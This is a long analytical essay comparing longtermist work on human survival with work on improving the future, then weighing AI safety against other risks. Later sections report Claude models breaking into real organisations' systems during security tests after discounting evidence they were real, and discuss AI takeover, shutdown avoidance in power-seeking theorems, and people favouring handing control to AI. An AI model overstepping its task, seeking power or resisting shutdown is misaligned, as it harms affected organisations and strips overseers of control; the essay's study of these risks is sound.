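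The ratio also falls below 1 whenever F is higher than S. Someone might think an AI takeover is 80% likely but humanity, if it avoided one, would achieve 80% of what it could. With S at 20% and F at 80%, survival is the larger problem by a factor of 16. MacAskill put the risk of catastrophe much lower, at a little below 20%, in the comments on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, a post on the forum LessWrong. So people who agree on every point of ethics may still disagree about the scale of the two problems, only because they differ about how dangerous AI is.

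The ratio is also sensitive to the choice of the 99.99th percentile, because futures may differ enormously in value. Suppose S is 80% and that, of the futures in which civilisation survives, 90% are worth 1 unit, 9.9% are worth 10 and 0.1% are worth 500. The average is about 2.4. The future at the 99.99th percentile is worth 500, so F is about 0.5% and the ratio is about 830. If the best feasible future were instead set at the 99th percentile, it would be worth 10, so for the same set of futures F would be about 24% and the ratio about 13.

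If the rarest futures were worth 2,000 units instead of 500, an ordinary future worth 1 unit would be within 0.1 points of zero, so the most common kind of survival would count as an existential catastrophe. Moorhouse touched on this in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, during the EA Forum's week on Forethought's series in April 2026 (Toby Tremlett, 2026, *Better Futures Highlight Week*). Moorhouse warned of a "missing mood" in measuring everything against the best feasible future. A world that achieved a tiny fraction of that value could still be far better than today's, and its joys would be real.

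### Replacements and rescued worlds

MacAskill and Trammell think survival may be worth less than the basic model implies, partly because other life could take humanity's place. The Earth will stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, and they think it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation if only *Homo sapiens* died out. They also think there is about an even chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe if nobody from Earth did.

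Suppose that after a pandemic killed every human, there was a 60% chance that a successor as good as humanity would appear. Preventing the pandemic would then save only 40% as much long-term value as it would if humanity had no successor. A delay of a few million years before the successor appeared would hardly matter in a future lasting billions of years. Nobody knows how good the successor would be, but an organisation that hopes for a great human future mainly because intelligent beings can learn and cooperate should expect some of the same from other intelligent beings.

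The possibility of aliens also lowers F. Let f be the expected value of Earth's future before anyone considers aliens, f* the value of the best one, and A the share of Earth's potential resources that aliens would use if civilisation from Earth didn't. MacAskill and Trammell assume that the two civilisations would split the contested resources evenly and use them equally well, and that value is proportional to resources. Then

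F = (f − fA/2) ÷ (f* − fA/2)

If f is 10, f* is 100 and A is 50%, F falls from 10% to about 7.7% and the ratio rises from 36 to 48. This increase is modest compared with the range in the table.

This argument counts against work on pandemics much more than against AI safety. A hostile AI that spread through space could take resources that aliens would have used well, so its effect on the universe might be negative. Strictly, preventing such a takeover would then count as Flourishing work in the model. MacAskill and Trammell don't want to win the argument by relabelling, so they set the zero point at a takeover by unconscious AI with worthless goals.

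Their other argument is that a world that needs rescuing is probably badly run. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. In a well-run world, F is 19% and the risk of catastrophe is 2%. In a badly run one, F is 1% and the risk is 38%. F still averages 10% and the risk 20%. But if a project prevents a catastrophe, the chance that the world was badly run is 0.38 ÷ (0.38 + 0.02), or 95%. The expected value of the rescued future is therefore 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19%, which is 1.9% instead of 10%. If both shortfalls can be cut by 1% in either kind of world, the ratio rises from 36 to about 185.

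The size of this discount depends on the danger. An asteroid is as likely to strike a well-run world as a badly run one, so deflecting it would save a future of roughly average quality. The discount should be much larger for a nuclear war that only reckless governments would start.

In some cases, a rescued world may even be better than average. MacAskill and Trammell consider the possibility that ideal software could do far more than today's software on the same computer. AI would then become dangerous faster, but a surviving civilisation could also create more value with the same hardware. They find this less persuasive than the argument about badly run worlds, because it's unclear how strong these connections are, though they call the matter debatable.

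### Who else would pay

MacAskill and Trammell guess that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than Surviving, accounting for both the amount and quality of the work. In *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better* (2026), Bentham's Bulldog, who now works for Forethought, estimates that around ten people are specifically trying to bring about a near-best future.

MacAskill and Trammell expect governments and the public to pay more attention to survival as the dangers become clearer. The US government values a statistical life at around $10 million, based on what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. On that basis, Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that would kill them all. MacAskill and Trammell don't expect anyone to spend that much, but they expect some of this willingness to pay to lead to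 actual spending. Hardly anyone has a comparable personal reason to care how people use the resources of other star systems.

Even within popular causes, few people may be working on the most important part. For example, many organisations oppose autocracy, but very few study how to stop a military coup that relies on AI.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They use Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war to calculate that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe over the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

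Shulman and Thornley then propose a package of measures that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. It includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, a system that monitors wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and research on AI safety. If the package lowered the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, it would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. Valued at $7 million each, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. They assume that the whole benefit arrives after ten years and discount it by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion. About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans who are already alive.

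The weakest number is the 0.1-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a vast number of worlds like this one, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That claim is a judgement, though the package would still pay for itself at a little over 0.06 points. They think 0.5 points is more realistic, which would make the benefits over five times the cost, or over 20 times with the government's main value for a life and a 3% discount rate.

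Shulman and Thornley conclude that longtermists should ask governments only for what ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports. A government that acted on the full value of future generations would have to cut pensions and medical care for tiny reductions in existential risk, and voters would remove it. They argue that following ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce the risk by almost as much.

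Their case can support prioritising either survival or Flourishing. If governments are likely to fund the package anyway, Flourishing looks more neglected because voters will never demand it, so a longtermist charity should spend its own money there. But if governments are failing to act in their own citizens' interests, survival looks tractable, because a small charity might achieve a lot by persuading them to act. A campaign that made the $400 billion package 1% more likely would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.001 percentage points, and few charities could reduce the risk that much directly.

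### Whether anyone can improve the future

MacAskill and Trammell say that if the case for Flourishing fails, it probably fails on tractability. They guess that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable than Surviving, which would roughly cancel the advantage of its being more neglected.

Self-interest is one obstacle to improving the quality of the future. Almost everyone wants to avoid dying in a pandemic, so campaigners for pandemic prevention mostly have to convince people that the danger is real. Campaigners for the welfare of AI systems would have to convince people to care about something new, and their success might cost the owners of those systems money.

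People can also do more on their own about survival than about the quality of the future. A foundation can stockpile protective equipment or pay for research on ultraviolet light that kills germs in the air, and a single company can invest in alignment. The obvious measures on AI rights or space require new laws and often agreements between countries. During the Forum's week on the series, a questioner in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* doubted that space treaties would ever matter, since a dominant power could ignore them and later governments could override them. Moorhouse agreed that nobody should expect binding treaties to hold. He thought other policies might still help, and that expansion into space could take decades rather than centuries, but he did not want space governance to become the next big cause.

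Timing complicates the comparison because questions about distant star systems will become urgent only after AI has advanced much further. By then, far more capable AI could work on them, and today's research may be irrelevant. MacAskill and Trammell think an organisation might reasonably discount such work by 90% and still find it worthwhile. They also warn that a new field takes years to develop. In August 2025 they thought the most neglected kinds of Flourishing work looked better if AGI was at least three years away.

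One commenter in the Forum thread wanted to solve the timing problem by pausing AI development immediately. Researchers could then study how AI should reason about ethics before companies build systems that people rely on for moral advice. Another participant replied that a pause might be ten times more useful once AI could help with the research. The commenter answered that AI might stay worse at philosophy and long-term strategy than at mathematics or coding, because there is no quick way to check answers in those subjects. If so, waiting for AI to do the work could let every other technology speed up first. This seems a good reason to start some of the philosophical work now, whether or not governments agree to a pause.

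MacAskill and Trammell are also optimistic, partly because they think tractability varies less than scale or neglectedness. Suppose that doubling the resources for a typical problem solves 10% of it. If returns are logarithmic, a problem that is ten times less tractable needs ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to make the same progress. A problem that is ten times more tractable is solved by a single doubling, and problems that easy rarely stay large and neglected. So tractability should vary by no more than about a hundredfold across most problems that people can make any headway on.

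Uncertainty is also a reason not to set the estimated tractability of Flourishing very low. If there is a 10% chance that Flourishing is as tractable as Surviving, its expected tractability is at least a tenth as high, provided that failed projects do no harm. MacAskill and Trammell add that the field contains many separate problems, which are unlikely to all be hopeless. Some, such as who should own resources outside the solar system, may be easy to influence because few lobbyists have taken a position yet.

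The history of AI safety impressed MacAskill and Trammell most. A decade earlier, someone worried about AI takeover could work for or donate to almost nowhere except the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and MacAskill and Trammell doubted that the field was tractable. Researchers then worked out better plans, machine learning advanced, and new organisations gave people somewhere to work. A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether anyone is safer as a result. This is a serious objection, because dozens of organisations can absorb money and talent without reducing the risk much. The example also suffers from selection bias, since ideas that never became fields are easy to forget.

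Other fields could copy a method from AI safety. AI safety researchers couldn't study superintelligence directly, so they studied smaller versions of the problem in existing models. People interested in Flourishing can similarly study which values to give today's AI systems, how those systems affect public debate and who may mine asteroids. In October 2026 Forethought published research on hard cases in the design of AI behaviour, on weak points in military AI command and on whether the first country to expand into space could lock out the rest. These questions are specific and somebody could use the answers, which wasn't true of the field's questions a few years ago. We don't yet know whether the answers will change any important decision.

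### Effects that could go either way

A deeper objection is that people may not know whether their efforts would make the future better or worse. David Manheim argues in *But is increasing the value of futures tractable?* (2025) that researchers have identified the main existential risks and know some ways to reduce them, if only by not causing them, but that the futures in which humanity survives are too varied and complicated to predict. Manheim thinks most attempts to improve these futures would help in some plausible cases and do harm in others, and that nobody knows how likely each case is.

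Suppose a project will make the future either 1% better or 1% worse. The expected improvement is 0.5% if the chance of the good result is 75%, 0.1% if the chance is 55%, and zero if it is 50%. The argument that tractability varies by only a hundredfold doesn't apply here, because it assumes that more effort brings more progress.

Replies to Manheim offered some evidence that people can deliberately steer the future. Nick Laing listed the abolition of slavery, women's suffrage, the ban on poison gas and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Campaigners fought for these specific changes in their own time, and many of the results have proved hard to reverse. Manheim mostly agreed, though he thought Laing overstated the role of protest. The examples support pursuing concrete reforms more than making grand plans for the distant future. They are also at most a few centuries old, so they don't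 show that such reforms last long enough to matter to a longtermist.

Tyler John and Derek Shiller both appealed to lock-in, the possibility that advanced technology could preserve an AI system's goals or an institution for a very long time. Manheim replied to John that this was an argument for AI alignment, which most people would classify as preventing existential risk. A lasting effect is also worth having only if it is good.

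Manheim's objection also applies to work on survival. A safety technique that makes AI more reliable may encourage companies to deploy it faster, and nuclear experts disagree about which policies make war less likely, as Shulman and Thornley acknowledge. But everyone at least agrees which result would be good. An organisation working on Flourishing can be wrong both about what its project will do and about what a better future would be. Protecting digital minds from cruelty seems much safer on both counts than deciding which political system they should live under.

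### Whether the units are comparable

Flourishing has a 36-fold advantage in scale and a tenfold advantage in neglectedness, so it would have to be 360 times less tractable for the next dollar to do equal good in both areas. At that point, if doubling the resources for survival would remove 10% of the risk, doubling those for Flourishing would remove only 0.028% of its shortfall, raising F from 10% to 10.025%.

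That standard looks easy to meet, but it depends heavily on the values of S and F. On the same assumption about neglectedness, the break-even figure is only 19 if S is 65% and F is 50%, and about 98,000 if S is 99% and F is 1%. MacAskill and Trammell guess that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable, which could defeat the case for Flourishing with the first pair of values but would barely weaken it with the second.

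MacAskill and Trammell's best guesses are that scale favours Flourishing by a factor of 100, and that neglectedness and tractability cancel out. If so, the next dollar should do about 100 times as much good there as it would if spent on survival. Forethought concludes only that Flourishing is "at least in the same ballpark". MacAskill and Trammell are right to be more cautious than their estimates imply, because the scale figure doesn't mean what it seems to.

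A comparison with medicine helps explain why. Suppose people live for 80 years on average, a certain disease shortens the average life by two years, and the longest feasible life is 1,000 years. A 1% cut in the harm from the disease adds about a week to the average life, while a 1% cut in the shortfall from 1,000 years adds more than nine years. The shortfall is therefore 460 times as large a problem as the disease. A medical charity would still be foolish to move its budget from the disease to ageing for that reason alone. It would want to know whether any treatment for ageing works, and the answer would be the same if the longest feasible life were 500 years.

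Comparing equal percentage cuts in the shortfalls of S and F has the same defect. In the example with futures worth up to 500 units, a 1% cut in F's shortfall is worth about 5 units. If the best feasible future is worth 10 units, the same 1% cut is worth less than 0.08 units. The scale of the problem has fallen by a factor of about 65. Any real project still does as much good as before, so tractability must rise by the same factor. The arithmetic is consistent if people adjust scale and tractability together, but people who guess that Flourishing is "10 to 100 times less tractable" probably don't have a particular percentile in mind.

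An organisation can avoid the problem by comparing proportional changes in S and F, as Ord does with survival and enhancements. With S at 80%, lowering existential risk by 0.001 percentage points does as much good as a treaty with a one in 800 chance of making the whole future permanently 1% better. This comparison requires an estimate of S, but not of F or of how good the best feasible future is.

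A low F leaves room for very large gains. If F were 90%, no project could make the future more than about 11% better, whereas at 10% a project could in principle make it ten times as good. That justifies spending money to look for such projects, though it doesn't show that anyone has found one. MacAskill and Trammell advise many people to build up skills or savings until there are more opportunities to contribute.

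### The Forum's debate

The EA Forum debated the same choice from 17 to 23 March 2025. *Discussion Thread* (Tremlett, 2025) sets out the statement that work "on the margin" does more good by making "our extinction" less likely than by improving the futures in which civilisation continues. "On the margin" referred to the next talented person or funder with no preference between the two. "Our extinction" meant the extinction of all intelligent life from Earth, and improvements counted only if they came from something other than preventing extinction. Some voters ignored or misread the definition of extinction, which left it unclear how to count an AI takeover.

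Forum users voted by placing their avatars on a line from strong disagreement to strong agreement (Tremlett, 2025, *Announcing*). *Best of*, the round-up published afterwards, shows the final vote as a picture without totals. Exact totals would reveal little, because voters could see where others stood and understood the statement in different ways. They also chose to take part, so they represent neither longtermists in general nor experts on either kind of work.

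The EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* reports that people kept asking what anyone could do to improve the future. Several voters thought Flourishing mattered more but favoured work on preventing extinction because it was more tractable. Tremlett agreed, and was also uneasy about shaping the future beyond ensuring survival. A vision of the future that seemed unobjectionable a century ago would probably look bad today, whereas most moral views favour avoiding extinction.

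On the other side, Michael St Jules saw no value in making sure that future beings exist, but thought that if they do, their enormous numbers make their welfare a priority. Charlie Harrison feared that people might treat digital minds as they now treat livestock. Shiller argued that few people are thinking about how to reach a worthwhile future. Another user objected that practically every political movement, from environmentalists to libertarians, is trying to do that. Shiller answered that those movements mostly assume the world will keep working as it has for the past 50 years, and that far fewer people are planning for a time when AGI is common. This narrows the claim that the work is neglected. An organisation that works out how a parliament should supervise an army of AI systems has little competition, unlike one that campaigns for democracy in general.

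Some people rejected the question. Peter Wildeford pointed out that much policy work on global catastrophes covers many dangers short of extinction. In *jackva's quick takes*, another user argued that few projects differ predictably in whether they favour survival or the quality of the future, and that arguing over the distinction in public would make the community look out of touch. The first point is fair for broad work on AI governance or great-power relations, but less convincing for vaccines or the ownership of asteroids, where the two aims clearly lead to different grants.

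During the Forum's week in April 2026, participants also discussed how ambitious Flourishing work should be. A philosopher named Rafael compared society to a ship that could either head for one small island, the near-best future, or keep improving its equipment to reach better waters reliably. Forethought's own essays suggest that the island is hard to reach, and a ship that misses it might end up nowhere good. Moorhouse agreed that some plans to reach a great future would be reckless, such as giving one group all the power and hoping it chose well. He defended aiming for great futures only as a rule of thumb for increasing expected value, and said that even the plan with the highest expected value might not be the right one.

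Moorhouse hoped that the two approaches would mostly lead to the same projects, since concentrated power looks bad under both. Rafael replied that the nearest improvement sometimes leads away from the best outcome. For example, a treaty that permanently divided space among today's governments might prevent a war over territory and so leave the next few generations better off, but make it much harder for anyone to use space's resources well later.

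## Where AI safety belongs and how much of the effort it deserves

An AI that killed every human might then build its own civilisation. That would count as extinction if the word means the end of humanity, but not if it means the end of all intelligent life from Earth. People who agree on every fact about AI can therefore disagree about whether to classify alignment as work on survival or on the quality of the future.

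### Human extinction and total extinction

MacAskill distinguished human extinction from total extinction during the EA Forum's debate in March 2025. Human extinction is the end of *Homo sapiens* and all its descendants, including later species and human minds uploaded to computers. Total extinction is the end of all intelligent life that began on Earth. Humans could die out without total extinction if AI systems survived, or if gorillas, for example, evolved into a species that could build a civilisation.

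The statement under debate was about total extinction. MacAskill pointed out that most alignment work then counts as improving the futures in which Earth's intelligent life survives. A voter whose top priority was stopping a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than any human) from killing everybody would therefore have had to side with improving the quality of the future.

Total extinction may also be much less likely than an AI takeover. One participant put the chance of total extinction this century well below 1%, because an AI able to kill everyone would probably outlive them. Another guessed there was a 1 to 5% chance of a disaster this century after which no technological species would evolve again. A takeover might not cause human extinction. One participant, who wanted more people working to prevent takeover, guessed that a takeover would have about a one-in-three chance of killing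 nearly everyone within a century.

The table classifies a single project, a technique that stops AI systems from seizing control, by what those systems would otherwise have done.

| What the AI would have done | If survival means avoiding human extinction | If it means avoiding total extinction | If it means avoiding existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killed everyone and filled space with worthless machines | Survival | Trajectory | Survival |
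| Kept humans alive but powerless in a nearly worthless future | Trajectory | Trajectory | Survival |
| Killed everyone and built a civilisation 80% as good as a human one | Survival | Trajectory | Trajectory |

Some participants would also call the first case total extinction if the machines weren't conscious. The last column follows Bostrom's definition and is the most useful for planning, because it sorts outcomes by how much value they destroy.

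The label doesn't change how much good the project does. Suppose the project lowers the chance of an AI takeover by one percentage point, and a future without a takeover would be worth 50 on a scale where the best feasible future is worth 100. If the AI's future would be worthless, the project's expected value is 0.5. If the AI's future would be worth 30, it is 0.2. The label leads to mistakes only if an organisation sets separate budgets for survival and trajectory, then counts the project under both or neither.

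MacAskill suggested replacing the two headings with four aims: making sure there is a future at all, improving the futures that humans control, improving the futures that AI controls, and making human control more likely. Alignment work mostly serves the last of these. Someone who replied to MacAskill agreed with the list but warned that a realistic project often serves several aims at once. Even so, the list makes it easier to see a disagreement about how much worse a future run by AI would be, which is obscured when people speak only of "extinction".

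### Whether replacement by AI would be bad

In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026), who directs the research charity Center for AI Safety, criticises two groups that might accept AI replacing humanity. The first group, accelerationists, believes that greater intelligence naturally displaces lesser intelligence. The computer scientist Rich Sutton, for example, has said that "we should not resist succession". The second group is utilitarian and might prefer a universe full of blissful AI systems to one with humans in it.

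Hendrycks considers the utilitarians more dangerous, partly because their view sounds compassionate and they can discuss it openly at work. He also thinks there are more of them. The researcher Andrew Critch guesses that roughly one in ten people who work in AI would accept the end of humanity because they expect AI to be morally better, and one in twenty because they expect it to be fitter to survive.

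Hendrycks allows that perhaps no utilitarian at an AI company would endorse extinction, but he worries about what they would do if they had to choose. If voters decided to limit the power of AI permanently, for example, a utilitarian employee might think the voters had locked in a poor future and release an AI that could overrule them, despite some risk to human survival. Hendrycks points to Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog and has argued for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs". He also cites Tom Davidson of Forethought, who has written that a takeover by a human might be worse than one by AI, though Hendrycks notes that Davidson was comparing AI with a single human ruler and not with a democracy.

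Commenters in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a thread on the EA Forum, replied that the effective altruism movement is almost obsessed with preventing human extinction. A utilitarian can also doubt that AI systems will be capable of wellbeing, or fear that they will suffer. Commenters also complained that Hendrycks treats an unwelcome conclusion as proof that impartial ethics is wrong, when slave owners would have found its conclusions unwelcome too. They objected to his alternative, Eigenism, which gives more weight to the wellbeing of those more closely connected to a person. One worried that it would justify favouring people of one's own sex or race, though Hendrycks denies that it supports racism.

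The most useful reply for an organisation setting a budget was that anyone who wants happy AI successors still has to solve alignment, because a misaligned AI would pursue some arbitrary goal instead of wellbeing. A commenter answered that an AI could be very good at maximising its own wellbeing and still wipe out humanity against its makers' wishes. That's possible, but it would take luck. Suppose someone values a flourishing AI civilisation as highly as a human one, and thinks an AI that seized power would have a 10% chance of building one and would otherwise create nothing of value. Preventing the takeover is then still worth 90% as much to them as to someone who sees no value in an AI civilisation. If humans stay in control, they can also hand over power later, whereas an AI that had taken power might never give it back.

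Hendrycks's worry is harder to dismiss when the handover is deliberate. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently, and thought this much better than everyone dying. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community supports a handover. Teslo had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before writing, so the figure is probably a rough impression. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks most AI companies know that handover is a bad solution but have no better one. The only alternative he knows of that is at least as good is not building superintelligence.

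A funder therefore can't assume that everyone who works on "AI safety" wants humans to stay in charge. It should ask applicants about this, and decide whether it values humanity's survival apart from the total value of the future.

### How likely an AI catastrophe is

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the total risk of existential catastrophe this century at about one in six. He estimated the risk from AI at one in ten, from engineered pandemics at one in 30 and from nuclear war at one in 1,000. McAleese (2022) points out in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that Ord's figure for AI assumes serious efforts to reduce the danger, so the risk would be higher without them.

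The largest surveys since then are by AI Impacts, whose *FAQ* says it surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* notes that the median researcher in the 2023 survey gave about a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports 2024 answers from 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large conferences. Most were academics with no company affiliation, and over half put the risk at 10% or more. The two surveys may have used different wording, so we can't conclude that researchers became twice as worried.

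People who work on the problem give higher numbers. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in existential risk and AI safety gave a median estimate of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, ahead of a summit on existential risk. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) says its research leadership would put the risk of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years above 10%.

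| Who gave the estimate | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AI this century | 10% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extremely bad outcomes such as extinction | Median about 5% |
| 1,580 AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment from AI | Over half gave at least 10% |
| Research leadership of MIRI, 2025 | Extinction without an aggressive policy response | Above 90% |
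| 59 people at a summit on existential risk, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | Median 25% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Human extinction from AI within ten years | Above 10% |

These numbers don't measure the same thing. MIRI's estimate assumes that governments fail to act, and the summit's includes pandemics and war. Most people at the summit had chosen their careers because they thought the risk was high, so their median may reflect who attended as much as it reflects the risk from AI. Conference researchers are a broader group, but knowing how to train models doesn't make them experts at forecasting civilisation's future.

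One person's estimates can also vary. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, as saying he would tell governments there is a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years. It also quotes him putting the existential threat at more than 50%.

A more precise survey covers much smaller disasters. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel how likely it is that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. According to *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster, a person with an unusually good forecasting record, said 70%. An accident that killed 50 people wouldn't threaten the long-term future, so these percentages shouldn't appear in an argument about existential risk.

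The ranking of the risks is more reliable than the individual estimates. Even if the risk from AI were 5%, it would be higher than Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics and 50 times his estimate for nuclear war. Someone who puts pandemics first has to think that AI researchers overestimate the danger from AI, that Ord underestimated the danger from pandemics, or that money achieves more against pandemics.

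### Why AI might come first

The timing of AI risk, as well as its size, is an argument for prioritising AI safety. McAleese uses Bostrom's distinction between state risks, which build up for as long as the world stays vulnerable, and step risks, which come with a single event. Nuclear war is a state risk. If its danger is spread evenly over the century, a funder that waits five years misses the chance to reduce about a twentieth of it. The creation of superintelligence is a step risk, so the same delay could leave the funder too late to reduce any of it. The median respondent at the 2026 summit expected a 50% chance of AGI by 2033.

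Short timelines also limit what money can do, because a new research group might need two years to hire people and produce anything useful. They strengthen the case for AI work that existing teams can expand quickly, such as testing models or advising governments, more than the case for founding an institute.

McAleese also compares the AI risk that delay would avoid with the other existential risks we would face in the meantime. He guessed in 2022 that a superintelligence built that year would have a 50% chance of causing catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research would lower the risk by about one percentage point. Ord's estimates for everything except AI come to roughly 7% a century, or 0.07 points a year. If both are right, delaying superintelligence by a year lowers the risk from AI by over ten times as much as the other risks add in that year. McAleese's one point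 a year is very uncertain, but delay would still reduce the total risk even if his figure were five times too high.

Good evidence on neglectedness is scarcer. In the 2024 survey that Alexander describes, 72% of the researchers thought AI safety research should have higher priority. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) describes the science of loss-of-control risk as nascent. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control, and they struggle to tell whether companies' training has only taught models to do well on alignment tests. A field with such basic gaps has room for more good researchers, even if it already has a lot of money.

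AI could also increase or reduce other risks. A model might help someone design a pathogen or help a small group seize a government. Franzen is less worried about AI killing everyone than about people using it to oppress and kill each other. Safeguards against such uses reduce several risks at once. McAleese, however, expects that an aligned superintelligence could prevent nearly every other catastrophe.

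This last point favours AI safety less than it seems to. Preventing an AI takeover might leave humanity with an AI that can stop pandemics. But preventing a pandemic could lead to the same outcome if humanity then survived the arrival of AI, which has about a 90% chance of happening on Ord's figures. Averting an AI catastrophe is therefore only about 10% more valuable than averting a pandemic that would have killed everyone. The better reason to put AI first is still that an AI catastrophe is more likely.

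### What current models show

AI systems have already done harmful things that nobody intended. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had given them access. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to conceal their actions. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four incidents. A wider search of about 481 million found no others as serious.

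The incidents show that a capable model can do harm while pursuing the task it was given. They are also evidence of weak oversight, since a leading company took months to discover what its own systems had done. They aren't evidence that the models wanted power.

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that severe hidden misalignment throughout its models was very unlikely, but acknowledged that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the report for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called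 the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto the review but redacted nothing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in November and drew on much more of the company's private data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

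If limited ability is what keeps the risk low, that protection weakens with each more capable model. So although these reviews are fair evidence that AI isn't dangerous yet, they also support working on it before the danger is obvious. They are much less help in deciding between AI and pandemics, because the safety of one company's models in July is weak evidence of how dangerous the models of 2030 will be or how much another million dollars would reduce that danger. Their most practical implication is that better ways to detect misalignment, and outside evaluators with enough access to use them, are worth funding.

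### Doubts about power-seeking

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out the main argument for AI takeover in six steps. Companies will be able to build powerful AI agents and have strong incentives to do so. Agents with the right goals will be much harder to build than agents that only seem to have them. Some of the faulty agents will seek power over humans, they will disempower all of humanity, and this will be an existential catastrophe.

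The argument for AI takeover relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will all seek power because it is useful for almost any goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that an agent may decline to pursue something useful. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The takeover argument needs a much stronger claim, that a wide range of AI systems would probably seek so much power that their success would permanently disempower humanity.

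One defence of the stronger claim is that training often goes wrong. For example, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, but it learned to pursue the keys themselves. When there were plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts such cases but thinks that systems with broad knowledge are less likely to make such crude mistakes, and that a slightly wrong goal wouldn't lead to catastrophe. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he asked whether it would give every human tumours to speed up the research, it refused and explained why that would be wrong.

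Alexander Turner and colleagues offered a mathematical defence in 2021. They define the power of a position as

power = (1 − γ) ÷ γ × average of (V − R)

where V is the value of the best plan available from that position, R is the reward for the position itself, γ is the weight on later rewards compared with earlier ones, and the average is over the goals that the agent might have. They prove that positions with more options give an agent at least as much power for most goals. "Most" here means that they take a set of rewards, reassign them among the possible outcomes in every way and count the results.

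Suppose an agent can either shut down or stay on and choose between two other outcomes. There are six ways to assign rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to shutdown and the other two outcomes. Shutting down is best in two of them, and staying on is best in four. If staying on gave the agent more outcomes to choose from, it would be best in a larger share of cases. Turner and colleagues conjecture that such agents would also accumulate resources at others' expense.

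Thorstad objects that wanting to stay switched on is very different from wanting to rule the world. He also imagines adding a harmless region called Dreamland, which an agent can never leave and where it does things like count sheep. If ten of the 13 possible outcomes are in Dreamland, the agent's best outcome will be there in ten cases out of 13. By the same reasoning, most agents would go to Dreamland, and engineers could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. If that seems absurd, counting possible goals is a poor way to predict what an agent will do. Training doesn't pick goals at random, just as upbringing doesn't make people equally likely to help an old lady or rob her.

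This is a strong objection to the theorem as a forecast, but the reply to the informal argument is weaker. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is poor evidence of what it will do in the middle of a long task, as the break-ins by Claude models suggest. The case for AI safety also requires only a realistic chance that one advanced system would seek catastrophic power and succeed, not that most would seek it. Thorstad argues that the leading arguments fail to establish the danger, but that wouldn't show that its probability is tiny.

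If the paper nevertheless persuades someone to lower Ord's estimate for AI from 10% to 1%, their estimate of total risk this century falls from one in six to one in 12, and engineered pandemics, at one in 30, become a larger danger than AI. Work on pandemics also becomes about 10% more valuable, because a world that avoids a pandemic is then more likely to survive AI. Someone who is only half persuaded should average the two estimates and get 5.5%, which still makes AI a larger danger than pandemics.

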